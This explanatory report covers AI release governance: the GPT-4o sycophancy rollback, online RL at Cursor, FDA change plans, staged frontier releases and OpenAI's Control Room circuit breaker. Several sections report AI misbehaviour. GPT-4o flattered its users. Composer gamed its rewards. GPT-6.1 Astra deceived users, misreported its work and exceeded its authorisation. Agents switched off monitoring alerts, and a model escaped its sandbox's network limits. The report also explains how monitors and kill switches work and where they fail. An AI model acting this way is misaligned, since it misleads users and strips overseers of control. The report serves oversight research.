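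OpenAI's automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour generally looked good before the release. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. None of the release tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI was researching related problems and its staff had been discussing the risk for some time.

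The warning came from expert testers who spend time talking to each new model. Some said this model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not name sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI chose to rely on the favourable numbers over these impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. ChatGPT then had about 500 million weekly users. OpenAI watched early use and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear something was wrong. Late that night the company changed the model's standing instructions, which quickly reduced the problem but did not remove it. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took around 24 hours because engineers had to keep the service stable.

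The A/B test probably failed because its measures included thumbs ratings, a signal that OpenAI had just trained the model to improve. A longer trial with the same measures might only have produced more favorable results. SQR partly guards against this in its early steps because its formula uses the absolute value of δ, so a sudden jump in approval counts as a risk just as a fall does. Xu and colleagues included gains because they had often seen a rise in a metric turn out to be bad.

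A slower rollout could still have helped if staff had read what people wrote as well as counting their ratings. One per cent of ChatGPT's users would have been about 5 million people, likely enough to produce many of the same complaints. But OpenAI expanded the release from the first users to everyone in about a day, and the complaints arrived after everyone had the update.

Afterwards OpenAI said it would block a release over problems with deception, reliability or personality, even when it could not measure them precisely and A/B tests looked good. It would also add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to its expert testers, and sometimes let volunteers try a version first. It promised to announce even small updates and explain their known limitations. It had not announced this update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle.

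### Models that learn from live use

OpenAI could at least go back to an earlier version of GPT-4o, because the model's weights did not change between releases. A model that keeps learning from its users is harder to roll back. Microsoft's Tay, a chatbot released on Twitter in March 2016, learned partly from its conversations. Within hours a group of users had it posting racist and abusive messages, and Microsoft took it offline after about 16 hours. Some of the worst posts simply repeated what people had told it to say. Microsoft had tested Tay with a range of users beforehand but had not foreseen a coordinated attack.

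Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, retrains models on live feedback within hours. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes a model that suggests a programmer's next edit and handles more than 400 million requests a day. In a simplified version of its training, the model gets a reward of 0.75 when the user accepts a suggestion, −0.25 when the user rejects it, and 0 when it makes no suggestion. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for suggesting is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), or p − 0.25. The model therefore learns to make a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is at least 25 per cent. The new model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions than the old one, and users accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate.

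This method requires examples of what the current model does. Once the engineers adjust the weights, their existing examples come from an outdated model, so they must give the new checkpoint to users to collect more. Each round takes Cursor 1.5 to 2 hours. Because release is a step in training, Cursor can't finish the learning in-house before releasing the model.

Jackson, Trapani and colleagues' *Improving Composer through real-time RL* describes a similar system for Composer, Cursor's model for larger programming tasks. Cursor collects billions of tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes) from people's use of Composer, converts their responses into rewards and uses these to adjust the model's weights. It then runs the new checkpoint through its test suites, including CursorBench, and releases it if it has not become significantly worse. The cycle takes about five hours.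 In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the model's edits stayed in people's code 2.28 per cent more often, and users sent 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages.

Composer also learned to exploit its rewards. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the model made an invalid request to a tool, such as a program that reads files. The model learned to make invalid requests on tasks where it was likely to fail, because this let it avoid a penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting such requests as failures. The model also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it lost nothing for code it didn't write. Cursor noticed that the number of edits was falling and changed the reward. Jackson and colleagues argue that live training exposes cheating better than simulation, because real users notice when they don't get what they want. That is plausible for broken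 edits, but less so for flattery, which GPT-4o users often liked.

Frequent updates make such a system hard to test. SQR would keep a change at 50 per cent for a week, but Composer could go through more than 30 versions in that time, so no version would last long enough for the test. Comparing each version only with the previous one may also miss a slow decline. If every update made the model 0.1 per cent worse in some respect, each would probably pass, but after 33 updates the model would be about 3 per cent worse. Also testing each version against a fixed older one would reveal this decline.

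Rollback is also harder, because when a fault has grown over many versions, the company has to decide how far back to go, and it loses whatever useful things the model has learned since. If the fault comes from the reward, as with Composer's clarifying questions, the model will probably learn it again as soon as training resumes. A company could reduce these problems by giving the live-learning version only to a small group of consenting users and periodically releasing a frozen copy to everyone else. The model would then learn from fewer people, whose work might not be typical.

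### Approving changes before they exist

A regulator reviewing every version of a model that changes weekly would soon fall behind. The FDA has faced this problem with medical devices. A device that analyses scans can improve when its maker retrains it on new data, but a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness normally requires a new application. The maker can instead include a predetermined change control plan, which describes future changes, in its original application. Once the FDA authorises the plan with the device, the maker can make those changes without applying again. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's briefing, the first plans appeared in 2020. Congress did not authorise such plans until December 2022.

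FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024, reissued August 2025) recommends that a plan have three parts. The first describes a limited number of specific changes, how often they will happen, and whether a person or the software will carry them out. The second sets out how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it and deliver the update, with the pass marks fixed in advance. The third assesses the benefits and risks of each change alone and of all the changes together. The maker should keep the test data separate from the training data, and compare each new version with both its predecessor and the original device. If a version fails for a reason the maker can't resolve, the maker must record the failure and not release that version. FDA also asks whether the maker has a plan for rolling back an update.

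In one of the guidance's hypothetical examples, a program watches intensive-care patients and sounds an alarm when they become unstable. Its plan allows the maker to retrain it to reduce false alarms, as long as its detection rate for real emergencies falls no more than a set margin below the original's. A version that passes can go to hospitals without a new application. If the maker then finds that a retrained version can also predict instability before it begins, it needs a new application to market the program for that purpose, because the plan included no method for testing such predictions. Departing from a plan can make a device illegal to sell, and the FDA can respond with seizure or an injunction.

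Makers have used these plans for real updates. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update to Fibresolve, a program that helps to diagnose a lung disease. The new version had to meet the same targets for sensitivity and specificity as the original, on patients whose data had not been used to train it. The maker also had to confirm that it performed no worse than the previous version for particular groups of patients. But *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports plans for only 28 of the 168 devices that the agency authorised in 2024, or 16.7 per cent.

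The EU's AI Act contains a similar exception. A substantial change normally requires a new assessment, but not if the provider defined the change in advance at the first one. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the law does not specify how detailed the definition must be. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* discusses a plan to add the same mechanism to EU device law, and notes that its main limit is that makers of innovative systems often can't foresee the changes they will want.

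A company could write such a plan for Alder. It might release retrained versions every week if they passed agreed tests, but go through a new gate before giving the model more tools, wider permissions or a different kind of user. Reviewers could then concentrate on the changes that amplify the model's effects. The tests would be hard to write because a general-purpose model has thousands of uses and no single pass mark, unlike a diagnostic program with a narrow purpose and a measurable error rate. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy in April 2025, so the GPT-4o update would probably have passed under a plan built on the company's existing tests.

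The two kinds of product increasingly overlap, because many new medical devices run on a general-purpose model owned by another company, which may update it at any time. Covington reports that the FDA still expects the device maker to evaluate the finished device. In its August 2026 discussion paper, the agency asked how makers could detect and respond to such updates, perhaps through contracts or technical controls. It also asked whether it could accept more uncertainty before approval if makers monitored devices thoroughly afterwards. The paper set no policy, and comments closed on 19 October.

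## What have staged releases of frontier models achieved?

Developers have also staged the release of whole new models, mostly because they worried that outsiders might misuse them. OpenAI did this with GPT-2 in 2019, and OpenAI and Anthropic did it in 2026 with far more capable models.

### GPT-2 in 2019

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, but published only the smallest of its four versions, with 124 million parameters. Versions with 355 million, 774 million and 1.5 billion parameters followed in May, August and November. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues explained in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) that OpenAI was worried about fake news, impersonation by email and automated abuse on social media. Larger versions tended to write more reliably, so OpenAI wanted to study each one before publishing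 the next. It also wanted to give the public time to become warier of what they read.

Researchers at four academic institutions studied the unreleased versions of GPT-2 under agreements with OpenAI. In a Cornell study, people rated the credibility of text from the three larger versions at 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91 out of 10. The small difference between the last two scores made OpenAI more willing to publish the largest version. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies.

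OpenAI also built a program that detected about 95 per cent of the largest version's text, but judged the program too inaccurate to use alone. OpenAI thought a working system would probably need to be 99.9 to 99.99 per cent accurate. Suppose one article in a hundred is machine-written, and a detector is wrong about 5 per cent of articles of either kind. Out of 10,000 articles, it would correctly flag 95 of the 100 machine-written ones and wrongly flag 495 of the 9,900 human ones, so about five in six flagged articles would be human.

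OpenAI monitored public forums for misuse throughout. It found people discussing spam and phishing, but no evidence that they had written code for either. Solaiman and colleagues attributed much of the early discussion to press coverage and acknowledged that they could not observe state-backed groups.

By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chip maker Nvidia had trained a similar model about five times as large. Other developers had published larger language models by November. OpenAI kept to its schedule anyway, to give the field an example of a complete staged release. The nine-month release produced useful research, but it probably kept GPT-2's abilities from casual users more than from capable attackers. The delay also seems to have done little harm, since programmers were already building writing aids and code-completion tools on the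 smaller versions.

### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

*The Deferral Trap* recounts that on 7 April 2026 Anthropic published a 244-page report on Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not intend to release to the public. The model was unusually good at finding vulnerabilities (software flaws that an attacker can use) and at writing exploits (the code that uses them). Anthropic reported that within a few weeks it had found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

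Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software, so that they could fix vulnerabilities in that software before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by 22 May the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities that they rated high or critical in severity. The internet company Cloudflare had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an older Claude model.

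Mozilla's figure is the most useful of these because it counts repairs. Anthropic did not say how many of the 10,000 flaws its partners had fixed, and it withheld most details so that attackers could not use them.

### Did defenders use the head start?

Anthropic has published more about open-source software, whose code anyone can read and volunteers often maintain. It used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, and paid outside security firms to check many of the results before sending them to maintainers. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) gives the May totals for reports and patches, and Anthropic (2026) gives the November totals, which include findings by other Claude models.

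| Open-source vulnerabilities | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |

The share of reported flaws with a known patch doubled from 6 to 12 per cent. But between the two dates, Anthropic reported about 150 flaws a week, while the number with a known patch grew by about 23 a week. At that rate, patching the remaining 4,458 would take nearly four years, even if Anthropic reported no more flaws. The true backlog may be somewhat smaller, because maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it and may decide that others don't need fixing.

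The main limit on patching was how much work people could handle. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down its reports. Companies fixing their own code moved faster. In three weeks, business customers patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities using Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model already on general sale. This suggests that many defenders needed staff and authority over the code more than a better model.

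A patch does not protect people until they install it, and publishing one can show attackers where the flaw was. *Open-weight models*, a collection of findings from the research group Epoch AI, includes an October 2026 test of this danger. Mozilla had published security fixes for Firefox that had not yet reached users. GLM 5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, turned such fixes into working exploits for six releases, at about $1,000 each.

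Anthropic's figures also warrant some caution. About five months into the project, Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared the company's totals with its public ledger of individual findings. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities. The ledger listed 202 fixed flaws, while Anthropic's dashboard gave 421. Maintainers had patched 18 flaws before Anthropic reported them. Among findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5 per cent high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3 per cent. Anthropic lowered three of its totals in November after finding many duplicates (Anthropic, *About this dashboard*, 2026).

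Defenders used the head start, but unevenly. Mozilla used it to fix flaws within weeks, while open-source maintainers received reports of flaws much faster than they could fix them.

### The general release of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic had said it would release a model of this class once it had strong enough safeguards against misuse. On 9 June, nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview, it released Claude Fable 5 to everyone. The same day, it gave its Glasswing partners the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, under the name Claude Mythos 5.

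Fable 5 relied heavily on classifiers, which are separate AI systems that look for dangerous requests. When a classifier detected a request about hacking, most topics in biology and chemistry, or copying the model by distillation, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats the safeguards across a wide range of tasks. They found none, though the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) made progress towards one in a short test.

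So the nine weeks gave defenders time to look for flaws and Anthropic time to build safeguards. In the month before the release, Anthropic doubled the number of staff working on the safeguards. After the release, these also restricted legitimate users. A biologist with a harmless question would usually get the weaker model, and Anthropic admitted that it had made the classifiers stricter than it would like.

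The release lasted three days. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, access to both models. A US official confirmed to Bloomberg that the Commerce Department had sent the order in a letter (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off access for everyone.

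According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had got Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that weaker models could do the same. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic objected that applying such a standard to every company would essentially halt new releases. It nevertheless trained a classifier that blocked the technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also flagged more harmless programming requests. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

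If Anthropic is right about the weaker models, the suspension prevented little harm and left customers without access for almost three weeks. But it showed that a company can withdraw a hosted model from everyone at short notice, repair a safeguard and restore access.

### The limited preview of GPT-5.6

On 26 June OpenAI announced three GPT-5.6 models, the strongest called Sol, but gave them only to a small group of partners. OpenAI said it did this at the US government's request (*Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, 2026). Earlier that month, President Trump had signed an executive order to set up a voluntary scheme under which companies could show the government new models up to 30 days before a broader release (Fortune, 2026). The preview went further than this scheme, because the government approved access customer by customer, according to The Next Web (2026), which cited Bloomberg.

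OpenAI had already spent weeks attacking its own safeguards, including with automated attacks that used more than 700,000 hours of GPU time. The preview was partly meant to test whether the safeguards interfered with legitimate work, since a programmer repairing a flaw may ask for much the same things as someone planning to exploit it. Trusted partners are well placed to report such interference but less likely to reveal criminal misuse or rare failures.

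Quartz (2026) reported that the general release began on 9 July, after the administration approved it. The public had waited 13 days. OpenAI had objected to making such a process permanent because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including those who defend computer networks. The wait was short, but it was a real drawback for a model that OpenAI considered better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at carrying out complete attacks.

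### The withholding of GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra at all. Earlier delays were mainly about misuse, but this decision was about the model's own behaviour. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told reporters that the model fell short on staying within its scope and authorisation and on reporting its work to users (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*).

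According to a *Wall Street Journal* interview quoted in the newsletter thezvi, GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive in tests than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, and was not always honest about what it had or hadn't done. It would proceed with a task without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its limits and preventing "laziness", or giving up at obstacles. Suppose that Alder, the invented model, is repairing a program but lacks permission to open a file. A lazy model would leave the job unfinished, while an overly persistent one would look for another way to open the file. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models, so a company that measured only completed tasks might have seen it as an improvement.

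This is the clearest case of internal learning preventing an external release. Researchers found the faults in internal testing, and OpenAI acted on them. In April 2025, by contrast, it had overruled its expert testers and released the sycophantic GPT-4o update. The model needed more training, so delaying its release without changing it would not have helped. OpenAI hoped to reuse the base model, the version before reinforcement learning, for later GPT-6 models.

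OpenAI also gave up fairly little by withholding the model, because GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old and customers could keep using it. Sam Altman described the decision as part of the normal course of business, since the withheld model would not have been good for users. The decision is therefore weak evidence that a company would withhold a model that customers badly wanted. It also did not address risks inside the company, where OpenAI had just paused training other, more capable models after an agent got around its internet restrictions.

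### How soon do rivals catch up?

A head start lasts only until attackers can get similar abilities elsewhere. One likely source is an open-weight model. Researchers estimate how far open models lag behind closed ones by finding when the best closed models first performed as well as the best open model does now.

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had been an average of four months behind the frontier overall since January. For cybersecurity alone, it put the lag at six to seven months in October. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the cybersecurity lag at four to seven months in July 2026, compared with six to ten for most of 2025. AISI tested the models on 70 short tasks and on simulated networks that they had to break into step by step. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched a four-month-old closed model on the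 short tasks but only a seven-month-old one on the simulated attacks.

The cybersecurity figure, six to seven months, is the better one for judging Glasswing. Counted from 7 April, that period ends between early October and early November. By 2 November, maintainers had patched 12 per cent of the open-source flaws Anthropic had reported to them. The comparison is rough, because Mythos Preview was an unusually large advance and AISI warned that its estimate was not a prediction of how soon open models would match Mythos Preview. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months of June.

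Closed rivals were much quicker. AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, in the same month as Mythos Preview, also made one of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen. Closed rivals can still add safeguards and monitor their users, so their arrival does not necessarily end the head start, but Anthropic could not have secured a long head start by acting alone.

The 13-day delay of GPT-5.6 was about 7 per cent of Epoch AI's figure for the cybersecurity lag and 11 per cent of its figure for the overall lag. That is enough time for a company to correct an overactive classifier, but too little to repair the world's software. The nine-week delay of Mythos Preview took up about a third of the cybersecurity lag. If Fable 5's classifiers kept the model's hacking capabilities from the public, the head start continued after its release.

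Withholding a model may also lengthen the lag, because it makes distillation harder. Estimates based on public models leave out any time the developer spent using the model before release. If a company uses a model internally for two months before releasing it, and an open model matches it three months after release, defenders would have three months to prepare, or up to five if the company gave them early access.

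Uren (2026) argued on the website Lawfare that progress in open-weight models had made the debate about restricting Mythos moot. The argument holds for any plan to keep such abilities from attackers permanently, but a temporary restriction can still be worthwhile if defenders can use the time to finish something important, as Mozilla did.

### Why an open-weight release has no later stage

Later stages depend on the developer controlling the computers that run the model, and it gives up that control when it publishes the weights. When Anthropic learned of the Amazon technique, it could change the safeguard for every user of Fable 5. If it had published the weights, people could have kept using their existing copies without the new classifier.

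Training a model to refuse dangerous requests offers little protection, because people with the weights can often train the refusals away. In AISI's tests, safeguards barely hindered the open models. One model occasionally refused a task, but the testers got past this by asking again. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes tests by SaferAI, a non-profit, in which GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or risky biology tasks. Releasing a successor that refused such tasks would not solve the problem, because an attacker could keep using GLM-5.2.

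A developer can still hold stages before publishing a model's weights. OpenAI published the weights of each GPT-2 size in turn, so at each stage it could only decide whether to publish the next. If the 774-million-parameter version had turned out to be dangerous, OpenAI could have withheld the largest version, but it could not have recalled the smaller one. A leak can also end a stage early. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) recounts that in 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before publishing the weights, but someone leaked them 12 days later.

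Some people think wide release is the faster way to learn. Chris Hay, an engineer at IBM, argued during a discussion of the GPT-5.6 preview that putting everything out in the open lets everybody discover the true problems, which developers can then fix. This works for faults that a later version can correct, but not for a dangerous ability in weights that people have already downloaded.

### Who gets early access

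Staging gives some people an advantage over others, and so far the companies and the US government have chosen who gets it. For Glasswing's second group, about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, Anthropic looked for software whose failure could be catastrophic. It estimated that a major attack on most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people. This is a sensible way to protect as many people as possible when places are limited, but it favours organisations that are already large, and a small hospital's software supplier may be just as exposed. Anthropic acknowledged that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would eventually need such tools.

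The GPT-5.6 preview was harder to judge from outside, because only about 20 organisations reportedly took part and most of their names were not public. Government involvement can also create a new inequality in access. After the June suspension, some US organisations regained access to Mythos 5 while Anthropic was still negotiating it for its international partners.

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) suggests a neutral "staged release board" that would decide who gets early access. The board could choose testers with a wider range of uses, and it would reassure auditors that the developer could not cut them off for publishing unflattering results. Selection would be fairer, but some people would still have to wait, and the board would need to work quickly to be useful in a 13-day preview.

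### Is the danger a sales pitch?

A company that calls its model too dangerous to release is also advertising how capable the model is. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier called Glasswing "a fantastic PR move". He denied that Mythos Preview was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. He also complained that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it.

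AISI's results count against part of this criticism, because a government institute with no product to sell measured an unusually large advance. But it also saw a similar jump in GPT-5.5, so the advance was less exclusive to Anthropic than much of the publicity implied. The secrecy that critics complain about is partly a result of the project's purpose, since publishing an unpatched flaw helps attackers. Anthropic responds by publishing a hash of each finding, a short code calculated from its details. When Anthropic later reveals the details, anyone can recalculate the code to confirm that they have not changed. This shows that Anthropic had recorded the finding earlier, but not that the flaw was serious, and Claude's severity ratings were often higher than the maintainers'.

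A release limited by a shortage of computing power can also look like caution from outside. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it included the model in subscriptions for only two weeks at first and planned to charge extra after that. It said openly that this was because it expected high demand and had limited capacity. Another company could present the same schedule as a staged release for safety.

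### What would have happened without staging?

Nobody knows how much misuse there would have been if these companies had released their models immediately. OpenAI saw no strong evidence that anyone misused GPT-2, but staging may have helped, the model may never have been very dangerous, or the misuse may have happened where OpenAI could not see it. Mozilla's tenfold increase compares Mythos Preview with an older model, so it does show what the newer model could do, but not that Mozilla would have repaired fewer flaws if everyone had received it on the same day. The advantage of staging is the attacks that did not happen before the wider release, which are much harder to count than repaired flaws.

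GPT-5.5 is a partial comparison, because it made a similar jump in April and was widely available by June. But its abilities and safeguards differed from Mythos Preview's, and attackers seldom reveal which model they used.

Glasswing could have provided better evidence. Its second group of partners joined about eight weeks after the first, so researchers could compare how many serious flaws attackers exploited in the two groups' software during those weeks. The first group may already have had better security, which would make staging look more effective than it was. Anthropic could have largely removed this bias by drawing lots among equally suitable organisations to decide who joined first. But with only about 200 organisations and few serious attacks, the comparison might still have missed a real benefit.

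## How does a circuit breaker for AI work?

A circuit breaker stops an AI model when a fault appears, much as the switch in a fuse box cuts the current when a wire carries too much. It is needed even with staged release, which limits how many people a fault can reach but doesn't stop the model. OpenAI published a fairly detailed description of a circuit breaker in November 2026, two months after an automatic stop failed in its research environment.

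### The parts of a breaker

Suppose Alder, the invented model, is working overnight on its company's code. A second program, the monitor, reads everything Alder does and scores how suspicious it looks. This score is the breaker's signal. If it reaches a set level, called the threshold, the monitor might stop Alder automatically or call an engineer, who takes longer but can recognise a harmless oddity.

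The company also has to decide whether to stop one task, everything Alder is doing, or all work by models of similar ability. Cancelling one task disrupts little work, so the company can do it on weak evidence. But if 10,000 copies of Alder share a fault, cancelling one task leaves 9,999 copies running. A breaker can also restrict a model instead of stopping it, for example by cutting off Alder's network access while it finishes its work on local files.

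Breakers can fail too. If the server that runs the breaker crashes, Alder can carry on with nothing to stop it (failing open) or stop until the server is back (failing closed). Failing closed is safer, but then every crash halts useful work.

The model itself might also interfere with the breaker. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Flags AI Misalignment As Agents Turned Off Safety Alerts* (2026) describes OpenAI agents that weakened and switched off alerts from an internal monitoring system during two coding tasks. So a breaker has to run on a system the model has no permission to change. In TechRadar's *'The models are really devious'*, Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, objects that software safeguards assume people can still shut the model down, and calls for real-time kill switches in the computing clusters themselves.

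Finally, someone needs the authority to restart the model after a pause. In July 2026, OpenAI described a monitor that can pause a session of its long-running model and alert the employee using it, who may let the model continue if the alarm was false. Letting that employee decide is quick, and they know the task, but they also want it finished, which makes them a poor judge of borderline cases.

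### Closed, open and half-open

Michael Nygard's book *Release It!* (2007) popularised circuit breakers among programmers. Suppose a shop's website uses a separate payment service to charge each customer. If the payment service fails, thousands of waiting requests can bring down the website as well, so a programmer puts a breaker between the two.

A circuit breaker can be closed, open or half-open. The names come from electrical circuits, where current flows only if the circuit is closed. While the breaker is closed, it lets requests through and counts failures. After perhaps five failures in a row, it opens and immediately refuses every request. A minute later it becomes half-open and lets a single request through. The breaker closes if that request succeeds and otherwise opens for another minute.

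The half-open state is useful for AI because it lets a system resume activity gradually. OpenAI did something similar when it restored limited staff access to its long-running model. Its engineers first recreated a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, this time with new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity.

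This kind of trial is less informative for a model than for a payment service, because a broken payment service will probably fail the next request, while a model with a rare fault will probably pass. By the rule of three, 100 tasks without a failure show only that the failure rate is likely to be below 3 per cent. Recreating the situations that caused the failure is therefore a better test than running ordinary work, though it will not find other faults.

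Restarting can also cause problems. OpenAI had an outage of about 30 minutes after a breaker paused part of the system that allocates computing power among its models. During the pause, other programs kept queuing changes based on information that was going out of date. When the breaker released, all the changes ran at once and took several inference engines, the programs that run models, out of service together. A laboratory restarting thousands of research jobs would likewise do better to check the queue first and restart them in batches.

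### OpenAI's Control Room

On 9 November 2026 OpenAI introduced Control Room, a central system for tracking and stopping models in its research infrastructure. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system covers all research work that generates output from a model, including training, evaluation and data processing.

A research job may use several models on different inference engines, and one engine may serve many jobs, as Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos* explains. Shutting down an engine could therefore interrupt harmless jobs while the dangerous one continued elsewhere. Control Room stops individual jobs instead:

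1. When a researcher starts a job, the job's code asks Control Room for a unique identifier. If a model will act as an agent in the job, OpenAI also requires an approved safety case.
2. Each time the job needs output from a model, it sends its identifier to the inference engine.
3. The engine checks that Control Room still permits the job, and only then produces output.
4. To stop the job, a researcher or a monitor sends the identifier to Control Room, which records the job as terminated. Every engine then refuses its requests, whichever model it asks for.

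The circuit breaker works even if the job's own code does not respond to an order to stop. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the code may keep running but can get no more output from the model. This stops an agent from choosing its next action. It does not reverse earlier actions, and a program the agent has already started could presumably keep running.

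OpenAI put the check in the engines because researchers write the code for their own jobs and change it often. Raj reported that OpenAI considered that code unsuitable for critical safety protections, whereas a model's output comes through a small number of fairly uniform code paths.

The engines handle too many requests to check each one with Control Room, so they store its recent answers briefly in a cache. If Control Room withdraws a job's permission just after an engine has stored it, the engine will keep accepting the job until the stored answer expires. Stopping a job can therefore take up to 35 seconds. OpenAI says it is working to reduce the delay to zero.

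Control Room fails closed, so if the service goes down, the engines refuse all requests until it is back. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that this already applied to research on frontier models in November, and that OpenAI was extending it to other research within days. Control Room can stop only the jobs that go through it, so OpenAI continually checks for models running outside it. Models that serve the public run on separate infrastructure with its own means of taking a model down.

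CIOL points out that OpenAI has not said how often it has used Control Room to stop jobs, or how many of those stops were false alarms. OpenAI also has not published independent tests of the system's performance. The maximum delay of 35 seconds is the company's own figure.

### Where the time goes

The 35 seconds begin only when Control Room receives an order to stop. The alert rules in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) show that the steps before that can take much longer.

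Under these rules, which OpenAI published in August, small classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token it produces. They pass anything worrying to larger and more expensive automated investigators, which examine the model's tool use, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of its actions. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting the activity. If a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects these teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

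A month later, a model in training got around its sandbox's internet restrictions, and the response took much longer than these rules allow.

| Step | Target | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| From suspicious activity to alert | 30 minutes | within 15 minutes |
| From alert to decision | 30 minutes | about 2.5 hours, including the stop itself |
| From order to halt | 35 seconds (since November) | – |
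| Total | 60 minutes 35 seconds | up to 2 hours 45 minutes |

Halting the job takes 35 seconds, only 1 per cent of the target time. If Alder took an action every ten seconds, it could take about 360 actions before the teams had to decide, and three or four more before the engines cut it off. An instant halt would prevent only those last few. Letting the monitor send the order itself, which Control Room allows, could save up to half an hour. These figures exclude the time before the monitor detects a problem.

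In September the monitor was quick, and Diario TI reports that a person began looking at the case three minutes after the alert. But the run "did not stop automatically as expected, leading to confusion" about whether it should have stopped, according to an OpenAI statement quoted in NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*. Staff may have taken the lack of an automatic stop as a sign that none was needed. Under the August rule, they should have paused the run about two hours earlier. Control Room makes a stop order more reliable, but a reviewer who is unsure whether to give one could still hesitate.

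Monitoring also takes extra computing power, which OpenAI estimates at roughly 20 per cent of what the monitored models use to produce output, though the figure varies widely between jobs. Before July, the company concentrated its monitoring on internal deployment and frontier reinforcement learning, and did not monitor every run that used tools. In August it required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, which it thought might have critical hacking abilities, it required monitoring whenever the model used tools.

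### Why most alarms are false

As with the detector for GPT-2's text, even an accurate monitor will raise mostly false alarms if dangerous runs are rare. Suppose a company does a million runs a day, of which 10 are dangerous, and its monitor catches 90 per cent of dangerous runs and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of harmless ones. Each day the monitor will catch about 9 dangerous runs and raise about 1,000 false alarms.

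The monitor will catch 9 of the 10 dangerous runs. It will also flag 0.1 per cent of the 999,990 harmless ones, or about 1,000. So less than 1 per cent of the alarms, 9 out of about 1,009, are real.

If staff spent half an hour on each alarm, the reviews would take about 500 hours a day, or 63 people working eight-hour shifts. Staff would also see more than a hundred false alarms for every real one, and might start dismissing alarms too readily.

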